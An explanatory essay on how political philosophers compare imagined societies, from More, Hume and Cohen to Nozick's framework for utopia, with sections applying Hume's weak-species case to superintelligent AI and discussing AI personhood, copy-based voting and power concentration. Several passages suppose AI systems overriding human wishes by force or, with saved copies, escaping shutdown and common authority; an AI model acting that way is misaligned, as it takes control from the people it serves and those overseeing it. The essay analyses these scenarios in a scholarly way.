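# Utopias and Dystopias under Advanced AI: How Political Philosophers Compare Possible Societies

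## What it means to compare possible societies

Political philosophers often argue by describing a society that does not exist. They set out its rules and its members, compare it with another society, often their own, and ask which is better, which would last, or what the members would owe one another. Plato's *Republic*, in which Socrates and his companions discuss an imagined city, is an early example. A *possible society* is a social order that nobody lives in but that someone has described in enough detail for others to judge it or compare it with another.

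Some of these societies include nonhuman minds, such as visiting aliens or machines far more capable than any person. Such machines have recently become a practical concern. *AI and Political Theory* (2026), a survey chapter posted in May, treats rights for AI systems as a contested possibility and considers which basic assumptions of political theory may need rethinking because of AI.

The most familiar possible societies are utopias. Thomas More coined the word in 1516 for an imaginary island whose people hold property in common. *Real Utopias as Destination, Process and Strategy*, by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, explains that the word is a pun which joins the Greek prefixes for "good" and "no" to the word for "place", so a utopia is a good place that is nowhere. *A Short History of Utopian Studies* (Fitting, 2009) says the word came to name a kind of literature only in the nineteenth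 century. Perlego's *Utopia vs. Dystopia* (2023) quotes Lyman Tower Sargent, a leading bibliographer of the genre, who defines a utopia as a non-existent society, described in considerable detail, that the author meant readers of the time to see as considerably better than their own. A dystopia is a non-existent society that the author meant them to see as considerably worse.

Under this definition, an imagined society is a utopia because its author intended it to be one, even if nobody would be happy there. This makes the category's borders vague. *Three Archetypes for the Clarification* calls sorting utopias from non-utopias, or even from dystopias, "challenging at best and baffling at worst", and gives Dante's *Paradiso* as a case with no easy answer. Sargent's *In defense of utopia* warns that people who are certain of the truth, and have the power and the will to impose it, create dystopia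 in the name of utopia. Calling a society a utopia therefore doesn't establish how it ranks against other societies.

A possible society is also much less detailed than what logicians call a possible world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* sets out one standard account, in which you start from a small state of affairs, say Anne working at her desk, and keep adding detail, such as music in the background and her husband on the phone next door. A possible world is the limit of that process, a state of affairs that could obtain and that is *total*, meaning that it either includes or rules out every other state of affairs. Nobody has ever described a society that fully. An account of an island's property law fits an enormous number of possible worlds, with kind islanders in some and vicious ones in others, and readers fill the gaps, often without noticing.

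### The four parts of a comparison

Any comparison of possible societies, even a small invented one, has a description of the societies, a fixed background, a standard for ranking the results, and a conclusion about the actual world.

A dry valley holds a hundred farming households and a river that yields a hundred shares of water a year. Under one law, call it Ration, each household receives one share and may not sell it. Under the other, Trade, each household starts with one share and may sell it to a neighbour. Ten years on, every household under Ration lives on 10 tonnes of grain a year. Under Trade, eighty households have bought extra water and live on 14 tonnes each, while the twenty that sold live on 6. That is the description. The fixed background is everything the two versions of the valley share: the same families with the same skills, the same soil, the same river. Since only the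 law on selling differs, a reader can put the difference in harvests down to that law. (The harvests are stipulations, of course. Nobody has measured them.)

An *external standard* measures how good a society is without asking for its inhabitants' approval. Trade does better on total grain, with 1,240 tonnes to Ration's 1,000, while Ration does better on the condition of the poorest household, by 10 to 6. Plato uses an external standard in the *Republic*. When someone complains that the city's guardians have nothing, though they could have everything the citizens own, Socrates replies that the founders aimed to make the city as a whole as happy as possible, not any one class. He does not ask whether the guardians accept that measure.

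An *internal standard* judges a society by the preferences or values of the people who live in it. Suppose ninety households under Ration would refuse to switch to Trade, and eighty under Trade (all but the ones that sold their water) would refuse to switch to Ration. Each law then meets the standard among the people who live under it, and ranking the two requires a further rule about whose preferences count. Another worry is that people come to like whatever they grew up with. In his 1891 address *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life*, William James took the internal view to its limit. He argued that in a universe with a single sentient being, whatever that being feels to be good is good. If there is a second being, and each is indifferent to what the other thinks, the same thing is good by one being's measure and bad by the other's, and there is no point of view from which to decide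 between them. Robert Nozick's model of utopia avoids some of these problems by letting anyone leave one world for another.

The valley example has so far been an *outcome comparison*, which ranks end states by how good they are. An *institutional comparison* ranks rules by the outcomes they are likely to produce, and it can reverse the verdict even when the standard stays the same. Suppose the standard is still total grain, but under Trade there is an even chance that one family buys most of the water within a generation and holds it back to raise the price, cutting the valley's harvest to 600 tonnes. The expected harvest under Trade is then ½ × 1,240 + ½ × 600 = 920 tonnes, less than the 1,000 tonnes that Ration delivers (assuming, generously, that the council never becomes corrupt).

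If *p* is the chance that one family corners the water supply, Trade yields 1,240 − 640*p* tonnes of grain on average, which is less than Ration yields once *p* exceeds three in eight. A water authority in a real valley can learn from this that *p* matters, but not that it should ban the sale of water. It still has to estimate *p* by studying actual valleys and decide whether total grain is what it cares about. Amartya Sen and Gerald Gaus disagree about how much anyone needs to know about an ideal society before ranking two imperfect ones.

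Outcome comparisons are especially exposed to gaps in the description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates this with three ways of distributing income among three people:

| Distribution | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 |
| D2 | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 |
| D3 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 |

A utilitarian who wants the largest total picks D2. An egalitarian picks D1 because it is the most equal, and a follower of John Rawls's difference principle also picks D1, because its lowest income is higher than the lowest in D2 or D3. Nobody picks D3. But suppose that in D2, A is B's slave and C is the overseer. In D1, B and C still exploit A in much the same way for one week a month, and only in D3 is A free. Most readers will now want to choose again. A utilitarian can fairly reply that income was the wrong measure and that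 a slave's misery would show up in a table of well-being. But this does not fully answer Nozick's objection. He held that the justice of a distribution depends on how people came by what they have, and a table of present amounts, whether of income or happiness, leaves out that history.

### Holding the same things fixed

Adrian Blau, in *The Logic of Inference of Thought Experiments in Political Theory*, compares many of the field's imaginary cases to controlled experiments in natural science, because the theorist holds every variable but one constant and looks at the effect. He recommends changing variables one by one and looking for interactions between them. He also distinguishes internal validity (roughly, whether the case isolates the effect of the changed variable) from external validity (whether the result applies in other settings).

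A dispute about socialism shows how easily a comparison of societies can change two variables at once. In *The socialist's guide to camping*, the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen (2009) asks readers to imagine two camping trips. On one, the campers put their pots, canoes and fishing rods under collective control, regardless of who owns them, and divide the chores according to what each person likes doing. On the other, everyone asserts rights over their gear and talents, and the campers haggle over the price of using a knife to peel the potatoes and then over the price of the peeled potatoes. Cohen thinks most people would hate the market trip, mainly because it lacks fellowship but also because the bargaining would take so much time.

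Cohen adds four campers who try to profit on the shared trip. Harry fishes well and wants the better fish. Sylvia finds an apple tree and wants lighter chores in return for the apples. Leslie alone knows how to crack some nuts and proposes to charge for the knowledge. Morgan claims the fish in a pond that his father dug and stocked thirty years ago. Cohen conjectures, without having run a survey, that the other campers would find all four greedy or absurd. Their claims rest on talent, discovery, know-how and inheritance, which are familiar grounds for unequal reward.

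The two trips differ in the campers' temper as well as in the property rules. A reader who recoils from Sylvia may be reacting to her meanness to her friends, and might not mind her owning the tree if she shared the apples. Jason Brennan (2014) makes use of this difference in *What the Mickey Mouse Club says about Capitalism*. He attributes to Cohen the test of imagining a world of saints and asking what economic system they would use, and he answers with a children's cartoon in which Minnie Mouse owns a bow factory, Clarabelle Cow sells muffins, Donald Duck has a farm, and nobody exploits anybody. On the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Brennan acknowledges that he compares ideal capitalism with realistic socialism, just as Cohen, by his account, compared ideal socialism with realistic capitalism.

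Brennan's parody works because once the villagers are as kind as the campers, their kindness can no longer count in favour of common ownership. But Brennan also claims that capitalism is better even when both sides are ideal. He argues that even morally perfect people have long-term projects, as a sculptor does, and that such projects often need sustained and exclusive control of objects. This argument is serious, but it draws little on the cartoon, which shows only that kind traders are imaginable. A defender of Cohen could answer that kind campers would let a sculptor keep her chisel to herself, and that villagers who are, in Brennan's words, "glad to give and share" already accept much of Cohen's ideal of community.

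A full comparison would need four societies: kind people under common ownership, kind people under private ownership, and grasping people under each. Property and character may well interact, and Blau's advice suggests checking whether they do. Private ownership might be harmless among kind people but brutal among grasping ones, or common ownership might break down only among grasping people. In either case, comparing just two of the societies could not show which rules are better in general.

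### Goals, tests and forecasts

People use imagined societies in three ways, and an argument that succeeds in one use can fail in another. An imagined society is a *goal* when its author wants readers to bring it about or move towards it. It is a *test* when the author uses it to check a moral principle against our judgement of a case, and a *forecast* when the author claims that certain rules would lead to certain results.

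In his address, James imagines a world that outdoes every written utopia and keeps millions permanently happy, on the one condition that a "lost soul on the far-off edge of things" lives in lonely torture. He expected his audience to feel at once how hideous it would be to accept that bargain. He was making a psychological point, that such feelings cannot all come from learned associations with pleasure and pain. But the case also challenges the principle that the society with the most happiness is the best one, and it can do so even though nobody expects such a world to arrive. Keith Dowding, in *Thought Experiments and Intuition Pumps in Moral and Political Philosophy*, describes the standard procedure as one in which philosophers revise their intuitions as well as their theories, so a determined utilitarian may still keep the principle and distrust their reaction to the case.

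A goal has to be desirable, and Cohen insisted that its desirability doesn't depend on whether anyone can reach it. According to Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he compared unreachable goals to delicious grapes that hang too high to pick. The grapes are no less desirable for that, though it may be foolish to jump for them.

Cohen's camping trip counts against the claim that people find sharing on equal terms unattractive in itself, because even most anti-egalitarians, he says, take such norms for granted on a trip. But it is very weak evidence about how a whole country would work. Cohen himself says that the circumstances are special in many ways, and that one may not infer that socialism across a whole society is equally feasible or even equally desirable. Campers are few, know one another, share one aim for a week, and can see for themselves who is hungry and who is gutting the fish. A government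 running an economy of fifty million people on the same principles would need some other way to find out who wants what and who can supply it. Ellen Meiksins Wood, who reviewed Cohen's book *Why Not Socialism?* for the London Review of Books, reports that he thought the main obstacle was this missing "organisational technology", and only secondarily human selfishness. Since the campers never face that obstacle, their success is no evidence that anyone could overcome it.

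Forecasting requires different evidence. *Compass Points* (Wright, 2006) distinguishes between desirable, viable and achievable alternatives. Viable alternatives would keep producing the intended benefits once in place, and achievable ones are those people could reach from here. Wright uses central planning as an example of a desirable idea that proved not to be viable, because its unintended consequences defeated its aims. Viability often depends on social conditions. He suggests that a generous basic income, paid to everyone without conditions, might work in a country with a strong work ethic and a sense of collective obligation but fail in an atomised consumer society. A comparison of institutions should therefore include such conditions in the background it holds fixed.

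Wright also argues that the limits on what a society can achieve depend partly on what its members think is possible, whereas a physical limit, such as how fast an object can travel, holds regardless of what anyone believes. A persuasive account of a workable alternative society can therefore make that alternative easier to reach.

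## Hume's imagined societies and the alien refugees: when rules of justice apply

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined changes in the conditions of human life and asked whether rules of justice would still be useful. Most comparisons of possible societies instead keep the conditions fixed and change the rules. By justice, Hume mainly meant the rules of property: who owns what, how it passes to others by consent or inheritance, and why people must keep their contracts. He held that these rules exist only because they are useful to the public, which implies that justice would disappear from any society in which it did no good. To test this, he imagined such societies.

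One of them is a society of unlimited abundance. The argument has five steps:

1. Nature supplies everyone, with certainty and without work, with anything they could want.
2. Everyone therefore has more than enough, and dividing goods into mine and yours serves no purpose.
3. If you take something of mine, I need only stretch out my hand for another just as good, so you have done me no injury.
4. Rules of justice owe their existence and their force entirely to their usefulness.
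5. So in this society nobody would ever have thought of justice.

Hume supports this with observations. Nobody owns the air. In large, fertile countries with few inhabitants, people leave land in common too. Where land is plentiful but water is scarce, they may own the water but not the land.

He then puts scarcity back and changes people's characters instead. If everyone felt their neighbours' joys and sorrows as their own, nobody would need boundary stones or promises. Hume thinks families come close to this, and G. A. Cohen's campers would too. He also considers the opposite extremes. People in a shipwreck or a starving city seize whatever will keep them alive, and a good man who has fallen among ruffians picks up the nearest sword, no matter whose it is. Hume is more careful than the poets because he changes goods and characters separately. In their golden age, the rivers run with wine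 and milk and nobody is greedy, so a reader can't tell whether abundance or the lack of greed made property unnecessary.

### Creatures too weak to resist

Hume also imagines a species living among us that can reason, but is so much weaker in body and mind that it cannot resist us or ever make us feel its resentment, however badly we provoke it. He concludes that the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would place no restraint on us and they could hold no property against us. He argues that society requires a degree of equality, whereas here we would only command and they would only obey, and that rules restraining us would be useless because we would never suffer for using our power.

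Rules of justice between us and the creatures would be useless to us but extremely useful to them, since without such rules they keep their possessions only as long as we permit. Hume's general thesis was about usefulness to the public, so his argument works here only if the creatures' weakness excludes them from that public. Hume has a partial answer. If rules of justice develop because each party gains from the other's restraint, then a party whose restraint brings no gain has nothing to offer in exchange. That is a plausible account of how such rules begin, but it doesn't follow that only those who helped begin them have claims under them. Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, notices that Hume describes even our relation to the creatures in words that sound social, such as obedience and tenure, while reserving "society" for rough equals whose interests help shape the conventions.

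Hume says that humans plainly stand in this relation to animals, but he is more careful about relations among people. He writes that Europeans' superiority over the peoples of the Americas "tempted us to imagine" the same relation there, and that Europeans then threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. In many nations, he says, men had reduced women to something like slavery, though women were commonly able to break up the men's alliance. Both examples are awkward for Hume because the strong evidently misjudge who is powerless, and in the Americas Europeans also abandoned the gentle treatment that he offers in place of justice.

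John Rawls turned cases like these into a list of what he called the *circumstances of justice*, the ordinary conditions in which people are able to cooperate and also need to. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) quotes the list from his book *A Theory of Justice*, and its items correspond well to Hume's suppositions.

| Hume's supposition | Hume's verdict | The condition in Rawls that it removes |
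|---|---|---|
| Unlimited abundance | Property has no use | Resources are not so abundant that cooperation becomes superfluous |
| Extreme want | Self-preservation replaces justice | Conditions are not so harsh that joint ventures must break down |
| A species too weak to resist | Gentle treatment, but no justice | Nobody can dominate the rest, and everyone is open to attack |
| Solitary beings who need no one else | They are incapable of justice | Many individuals live in one territory at the same time |

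Hume used the conditions to explain where justice comes from, while Rawls made them the background to the *original position*, an imagined choice in which people pick principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Their ignorance makes the choice fair, and the circumstances of justice give them a reason to agree on principles at all.

The two ideas are hard to reconcile, as the political philosopher Brian Barry (1989) shows in *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, a section of his book *Theories of Justice*. If Rawls relied on the circumstances of justice alone, he would have to exclude animals. But he says that having the capacity for a sense of justice is enough to be owed justice, declines to say that it is necessary, and includes infants, who will develop the capacity only later. Barry asks why a monkey or a dog can't have a representative in the original position if a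 day-old infant can.

### Goods that stay scarce

If machines made food, clothes and houses almost free, people would have something like Hume's society of abundance, and his argument would apply to those goods. It wouldn't apply to everything, because some goods have no equally good replacement, and taking one of those could still injure its owner.

Land can stay scarce even when machines make other goods abundant. Hume partly recognizes this, since he says that people leave land in common only where there is plenty of it. Suppose a hundred families want to live on a beach with room for ten. Even if machines multiply every harvest by ten, ninety families will have to live elsewhere. Some of them might be happy with an artificial beach, but those who want the original need a rule for deciding who gets it.

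Status is scarce by definition. Two poets who each want to be the most admired on the island can't both succeed, however much the machines produce. Hume stipulates that nature supplies whatever a "luxurious imagination" could desire. If that includes the poets' wish, his society is impossible as well as unlikely. He seems to mean only "external conveniencies", but he fills his people's days with music, poetry and conversation without considering that people compete at these too. In *Of the Origin of Justice and Property*, a section of his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume had described humans as having numberless wants and slender means. More production increases the means, but it can't satisfy competing wants for status.

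Power is even harder to make abundant, because giving one person a larger say in a decision gives someone else a smaller one. Hume's abundance also comes from nature, without work or any risk that it will stop. Abundance that comes from machines can stop, and whoever can switch them off has power over everyone who depends on them for food, even if they never do it. In such a society, rules about who may control the machines would be far more useful than rules about who owns which food. Artificial minds might also compete with people for resources. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that these minds would need computing power and energy where humans need food and shelter, and that both sets of needs draw on the same resource base. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are unsure whether this would make humans and machines depend on each other as humans do.

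Some wrongs have little to do with scarcity. A man with everything he wants can still hit his neighbour or break a promise. A dissertation chapter, *Hume's Account of the Scope of Justice*, argues that Hume, properly understood, escapes the old objection that he reduces justice to property and so leaves out promises, obedience to law and restraint from violence. Whether or not the chapter is right, Hume's conclusion about abundance is limited. It follows if justice covers only property in goods that nature can replace, but it is then a modest conclusion, and people in a society of abundance still need justice if it also covers promises and violence.

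### Humans as the weaker species

In *Theories of Justice*, Barry also reversed Hume's other case, that of a species weaker than humans. *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac, 2015) reports his comment that humans would themselves be the weak species if they met one with sufficiently advanced technology. The same would be true if they met a *superintelligence*, an artificial system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Robert Nozick wondered how beings above us might rank us, and Bernard Williams asked whether humans should side with their own kind against such visitors, but Barry's reversal requires only a difference in power.

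On Hume's premises, machines that we could neither resist nor hurt would owe us only gentle treatment, and we would keep our houses and savings by their permission. According to Zagorac, Barry thought that rules of justice would then immediately stop applying even among humans. Hume's text doesn't support so strong a claim. He says that the weak creatures could have no right or property "exclusive of such arbitrary lords", which seems to leave them free to have property against one another. They would still be roughly equal to one another and not have quite enough to go round, so rules of justice would be as useful to them as ever, unless the lords kept interfering.

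Zagorac thinks gentle usage is better than no protection but not enough. People feel humanity toward many others but act on it mostly for those close to them. Hume admires people who do more, but by his standards nobody is vicious for failing to help those outside their own circle. He also gives no guidance on which interests of the weak the strong should consider. Zagorac reads him as holding that when these interests conflict with those of the strong, the strong need not protect them at all.

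Even real kindness can lead people to mistreat those they want to help. Zagorac recounts an example from the philosopher Michael Ridge, in which people on a spaceship find rational beings whose planet faces ecological disaster. The travellers can take them to another planet where they would live just as well. The inhabitants understand the danger but refuse to go, so the travellers move them by force, convinced that they are doing good. If the travellers were machines and the inhabitants were human, the machines could override us on every question we cared about and still be humane in Hume's sense.

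The machines might not be humane. In Hume's account, humanity depends on sympathy, through which one thinking being comes to share another's feelings, and on a good will that is innate in human nature. The weak species in his story had human masters, who could be expected to have both, but nothing guarantees either in a machine.

Machines might not be that much stronger than people. Hume requires the weak to be incapable of *all* resistance, and people who can cut the power to a data centre can still resist. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that even an AI system with roughly human abilities could easily split into many agents, restore itself from a saved copy and survive indefinitely. They leave open whether such a being would be roughly our equal in Rawls's sense.

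### Does justice depend on power?

Barry accepts Hume's account as a theory of when moral constraints will actually work. It explains how victors have treated the vanquished, how European settlers treated native peoples in North America and Australia, and how humans treat animals. But he denies that it is an account of what is just, because he distinguishes a bargain for mutual advantage from what can withstand impartial appraisal. A theory that reduces morality to such bargains can't imply a direct duty not to make animals suffer, since animals can't join in a moral practice and promise restraint in return.

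To get an impartial answer, Barry considers extending the original position to all sentient beings, who would negotiate aboard Noah's Ark without knowing their own species. He sees no objection in principle but doubts that this helps much. Once we accept that bears suffer in bear-baiting, we already have grounds to condemn it, and imagining being a bear only adds puzzles about identity. The same could be said of imagining oneself under machine rule, but that exercise does have one use. A reader who accepted Hume's verdict on the weak species while picturing humans as the lords, but rejects it once humans are the subjects, learns that their acceptance depended on which side they expected to be on.

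Martha Nussbaum objects to Hume's remedy as well as to his exclusion. In *The Moral Status of Animals*, Nussbaum (2018) warns that our interest in a comfortable way of life easily corrupts sympathy, and that we need theories of justice partly to correct for this. In *Beyond the social contract*, Nussbaum (2004) traces the problem to the idea of a contract for mutual advantage among rough equals, which pushes aside people with cognitive impairments as well as animals. Her alternative, the capabilities approach, starts from what a creature needs to live a decent life, and treats a person as a social and needy animal whose dignity doesn't depend on being productive. By that standard, humans who could no longer contribute to a machine economy would keep all their claims to justice.

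An argument for machines' rights also leaves power out. According to *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, two entities can deserve different degrees of moral consideration only if some relevant difference between them explains it. Some possible AIs differ from human beings in no relevant respect, so they deserve similar consideration. A follower of Hume could reply that power *is* a relevant difference, but then a woman too ill to resist anyone would lose her claims of justice, which very few people would accept. Hume did write of a separate species, and Zagorac cites one interpreter, Simon Hope, who takes this to mean that humans never differ so greatly among themselves. On that reading the sick woman keeps her claims because she is counted as an equal despite her weakness, which seems closer to conceding the critics' objection than answering it.

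Defenders of mutual advantage have a better reply, which is that their theory can at least explain why anyone complies with justice. Barry and Nussbaum tell the strong what they owe, but a being that gains nothing by meeting those obligations may ignore them. The theory also allows for changes in who is covered by justice. Zagorac points out that Hume's conventions are open to revision, so a group that finds a way to make its resentment felt can fight for better terms, and the strong may come to see a wider public interest in including it. Hume describes rules of justice spreading from families to whole societies, and then to dealings between societies, as people interacted more.

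The practical advice for humans facing stronger machines would be to stay useful and hard to ignore. This is good advice, but it doesn't help in the case that worries people most, a superintelligence with nothing to gain from us and nothing to fear. Both sides might gain by signing a treaty early, before either knows which will be stronger. But if the treaty binds each side only while it is useful to that side, it lapses once one of them has clearly won. On Barry's view, the losers can at least justifiably say that the winners have wronged them, but neither theory shows how to get the winners to care.

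### Ten million refugees

Hume's weak species has always lived among its masters, and the relation between them never changes. The first essay of *AI as a Constitutional Moment*, a 2025 Effective Altruism Forum series by a writer posting as atb, instead opens with ten million refugees from a distant planet crash-landing on an alternative Earth, with no way to leave. The aliens are enough like humans to coexist with them, but have different needs, values and capabilities. The two species have to build a civilisation in which both can flourish.

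The essay calls this a *constitutional moment*, a period when ordinary politics isn't enough and people must renegotiate the basic structures of their society. Those structures include laws and institutions, everyday norms about how to treat friends and strangers, and ideas about what it means to live well. The moment can last for decades and need not produce a written document. The people of the first permanent settlements may have gone through one without realising it.

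The essay also holds that the parties must construct their shared norms and cannot merely discover them. Its author is a moral anti-realist "six days of seven", and on those days thinks that people create moral values. But the author defends construction even if there are moral truths, because those truths may permit several kinds of society, and people would still have to choose one. Values imposed by force, even correct ones, would also leave people alienated from their own society. Construction has limits, though. Existing norms restrict how people may revise them, negotiations can fail at their aim of living well together, and valuing difference doesn't commit anyone to tolerating slavery or genocide.

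The seventh-day argument is more useful because it doesn't depend on settling whether moral truths exist. However, it doesn't determine who takes part. If norms come from deliberation among the members of a society, somebody must already have decided who the members are, and humans could debate openly about the aliens without including any of them. The essay includes both species from the start. Hume would first want to know how strong the aliens are. Ten million refugees among eight billion humans are about one in eight hundred. If they landed with nothing, then by his reasoning they would get gentle usage. Humans would have every reason to negotiate, or even plead, if the aliens had weapons that could flatten every city. The story doesn't specify the aliens' strength, so a reader who finds it obvious that they deserve a voice is either assuming rough equality or, like Barry, thinks that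 power is irrelevant.

The essay argues that AI counts as such a moment, partly because its effects would be so broad. AI could change employment, health care, education and war, and introduce a new class of agents that pursue complex goals on their own and might one day be conscious. The change could also be quick. Companies can adopt AI without building new factories, as many had to when they moved from steam to electricity, and students began using it without waiting for their universities to decide. AI that helps with AI research could speed up the change further.

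The remaining reason is that power may gather in the hands of whoever controls the machines. Rulers have always needed millions of people to interpret and carry out their decisions, and to do the work and the fighting, but they may not if machines can do these things. This seems the most important reason, because broad and rapid change gives people a lot to renegotiate, and their bargaining power affects whether anyone has to negotiate with them.

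In a footnote, the essay connects this to Thomas Hobbes, whose account of the state assumes that people have similar abilities. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by secret plotting or by joining with others in the same danger. Nobody can feel safe for long on their own strength, so everybody has a reason to accept a common power that keeps the peace. This argument works even if some people are cleverer or stronger than others, as long as everyone is easy to kill. An AI system with saved copies in several countries is not easy to kill, at least by the means Hobbes had in mind. If it could also defend those copies against everyone else, it would lack the reason he gives for submitting to a common authority.

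### Newcomers with owners

Companies make, copy and own AI systems, whereas the refugees arrive with a history of their own, in a fixed number, and belong to nobody. Each of these differences would change the negotiation.

Unlike the aliens, who had values before they met us, an AI system gets much of its outlook from its maker. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, describes the 79-page constitution that the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026 for its model Claude. The document sets out how Claude should behave and explains why. If a system trained on such a text accepted a proposed settlement, its acceptance would be rather weak evidence that the settlement was fair to it, much as testimony is weak when one of the parties has coached the witness. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) objects on behalf of the public, arguing that an earlier Anthropic constitution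 reflected the company's own values and did not come from a democratic process or "constitutional moment".

Humans also never had to decide whether the aliens should exist, as they do with AI. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI with a sense of justice and a conception of the good would be a person with valid claims on us, even if it felt nothing. They think that no current system qualifies and that such systems will probably not appear unless somebody sets out to build them. They report that since 2022 a dozen US states have considered bills to deny AI systems legal personhood in advance. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which a range of political and civil organisations endorsed in 2026, goes further and includes a request that developers not design systems that would deserve personhood. If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right, only the request to developers avoids the moral problem,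 because an AI that met their conditions would still be a person if a legislature denied it legal status.

One vote per person is hard to apply to AI citizens that can be copied. If ten million of them have one vote each and their number doubles ten times, they will have 10.24 billion votes, more than all the humans alive, even though nobody's opinions have changed. Giving each family of copies a single vote would prevent this, but copies can diverge after they split, and later merge again. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that there is any clear answer to how many persons such a system contains. They raise the possibility of separate constitutional orders for humans and artificial persons, but don't say how to separate the two.

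When AI systems are owned, their owners also become parties to any negotiation. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, argues that a few private firms are already writing the rules of a system through which American citizens read, deliberate and decide, and that the people inside it have "no exit and no voice". The forum essay recognises that AI could concentrate power in its controllers' hands, but its aliens have no controllers. A closer case would be a company that grew the ten million in its own laboratories, trained them as it liked, rented them out by the hour and could quickly produce ten million more. The people of that Earth would have to negotiate with the company even more than with the aliens.

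## Nozick's model of utopia: worlds that anyone may leave

Hume's weak species and the ten million refugees have to live alongside whoever is already there. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) instead imagined that anyone who dislikes a world can leave it and make another. He presented the chapter on utopia at a symposium on the subject in 1969, before he wrote the rest of the book, which defends the *minimal state*. This state protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces their contracts and does nothing more. In the preface, Nozick grants that it may seem "pale and unexciting", and he turns to utopian theory to see whether a minimal state can inspire anyone.

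Nozick also intends the chapter as a separate argument for the minimal state. The rest of the book depends on a theory of individual rights that many readers reject, but he says his argument about utopia does not. Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that critics therefore can't dismiss the chapter just by rejecting the theory of rights.

### Imagining a world and leaving it

Nozick asks you to imagine a world to live in. It can leave out people who are now alive and include people who never existed. Every rational inhabitant may stay or, as you did, imagine a world of their own and move there, and the inhabitants of that world may do the same. If enough people leave your world, you may want to abandon it too. He then asks whether this process ever produces worlds in which everyone chooses to stay, and what such worlds would have in common.

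Nozick calls a world that all its rational inhabitants may leave an *association*. A world that stops some of them from leaving for an association they can imagine is an *east-berlin*. An association is *stable* if none of its members can imagine another association that they believe would be stable and would rather belong to. Stability is therefore an internal standard. By "rational" Nozick means having whatever properties give human beings their full rights, and in this chapter he doesn't say what those are. Anyone who uses the model therefore has to decide first whether Hume's weak creatures, or machines, should have the power to leave.

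You couldn't make yourself absolute monarch of a stable association. Your subjects would be better off in the same world without you, so they would move there together. More generally, no smaller group within a stable association could make all its members better off by seceding. In economics, the *core* is the set of divisions of goods that no group can improve on in this way. Nozick borrows the idea, but he warns that economists' theorems about the core don't carry over directly, because his model is more complicated.

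Members may compare their world only with others they believe would be stable. Suppose Ann's favourite world is one where everybody else cooks for her. She knows the cooks would leave, so this daydream doesn't count against the world she lives in. If daydreams like this counted, hardly any world would be stable.

This restriction also makes the definition circular, because it defines "stable" partly in terms of being stable. Nozick says that this "won't do". He considers a simpler definition, a group that will last and that nobody will leave, but thinks it is too loosely connected to theory to yield interesting results. Bader considers the circularity harmless. A world is stable if its members can imagine no better one, or if every better one they imagine would be unstable because a still better and stable world would draw people away from it, and so on. This chain of conditions may never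 end, but each condition has a clear meaning.

Bader adds that there can be stable worlds only if the ranking of worlds has an upper limit. This condition is important. Take people who all rank worlds in the same order and judge correctly which would last. If one world is best, it is stable because nothing beats it, and every other world is unstable because the best one beats it. Now suppose that there is always a better world. If no world is stable, then no world has a better *stable* rival, which makes every world stable. If some world is stable, every world above it must be unstable, but any of those has only unstable worlds above it, which makes it stable after all. Both suppositions contradict themselves, so for these people the definition works only if the ranking has a top. Bader thinks an upper limit is plausible because the model ranks only institutions, and not everything that makes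 a life go well. (It follows that the inhabitants of a "utopian" world in this sense could still be miserable.)

Someone who imagines a world and its inhabitants could fill it with slaves who most want to live there. The slaves would never leave, so the world would count as stable. Nozick therefore forbids imaginers to describe a world from which it logically follows that the inhabitants most want to live there, or most want to live with a certain kind of person and obey him. An imaginer who believed some theory of conditioning could also give people a past that would produce the same wish, so Nozick forbids imaginers to use causes that they know will have this effect. They may use causes whose effects they don't know about, since they can't exploit those.

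Nozick says that wishes of this kind would block his argument about what each person receives, and that there is also an independent intuitive reason to exclude them. He needs the independent reason, because protecting a conclusion is not a good reason to adopt a rule. The ban also has a gap, which he partly admits, because imaginers may still fill a world with people who accept a general principle that happens to favour the imaginer. A tall imaginer could apparently choose people who sincerely believe that tall people deserve a larger share. Bader suggests that populations could instead be random, which would close the gap but leave people able to choose only the rules of their world and not their neighbours.

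### Why nobody takes more than they contribute

Suppose an association produces 100 units of goods with a member called Mira and 92 without her. Her *marginal contribution* is the difference, 8 units.

| Mira takes | The others keep | The others would have without her | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 88 | 92 | They leave and form the same association without her |
| 8 | 92 | 92 | They neither gain nor lose by keeping her |
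| 5 | 95 | 92 | They gain 3, so a rival can afford to offer her more |

If Mira demands 12, the others lose 4 by staying with her. Nozick observes that they face the same decision as if they already lived without her and she applied to join on those terms, and they would turn her down.

Mira needn't accept much less than 8 either. A rival association that would also gain 8 from her presence can offer her 6 and still be 2 better off. Another can then offer 7, and a third 7.5. The associations can't agree to keep their offers low, because she can always imagine another that would offer more. Nozick concludes that in every stable association each person receives their marginal contribution, as workers do in economists' model of a competitive market.

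The argument for the upper limit is sounder than the argument for the lower one, though it assumes that the others can agree on how to share their 92 units. Nozick notes that a group might stay put because it couldn't agree. The lower limit requires rivals to whom Mira is worth as much as she is to her own association. In the model she can create such rivals by imagining them, which actual people can't do. If the only other association within reach would gain 3 units from her, her own can keep her by giving her slightly more than 3.

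Applying this reasoning to every member at once raises a further difficulty. Suppose the association has 100 units to share among ten members, all like Mira, so that it loses 8 units whichever of them leaves. If nobody takes more than 8, the members take at most 80 in total. Sharing out all 100 therefore gives somebody more than 8, and the other nine would do better without that person. With equal shares, for example, each member gets 10, but any nine could leave and get 92 ÷ 9, or about 10.2 each. No division of the 100 units makes this association stable. If the loss from one departure were 10 rather than 8, equal shares would match contributions exactly and nobody would have a reason to leave.

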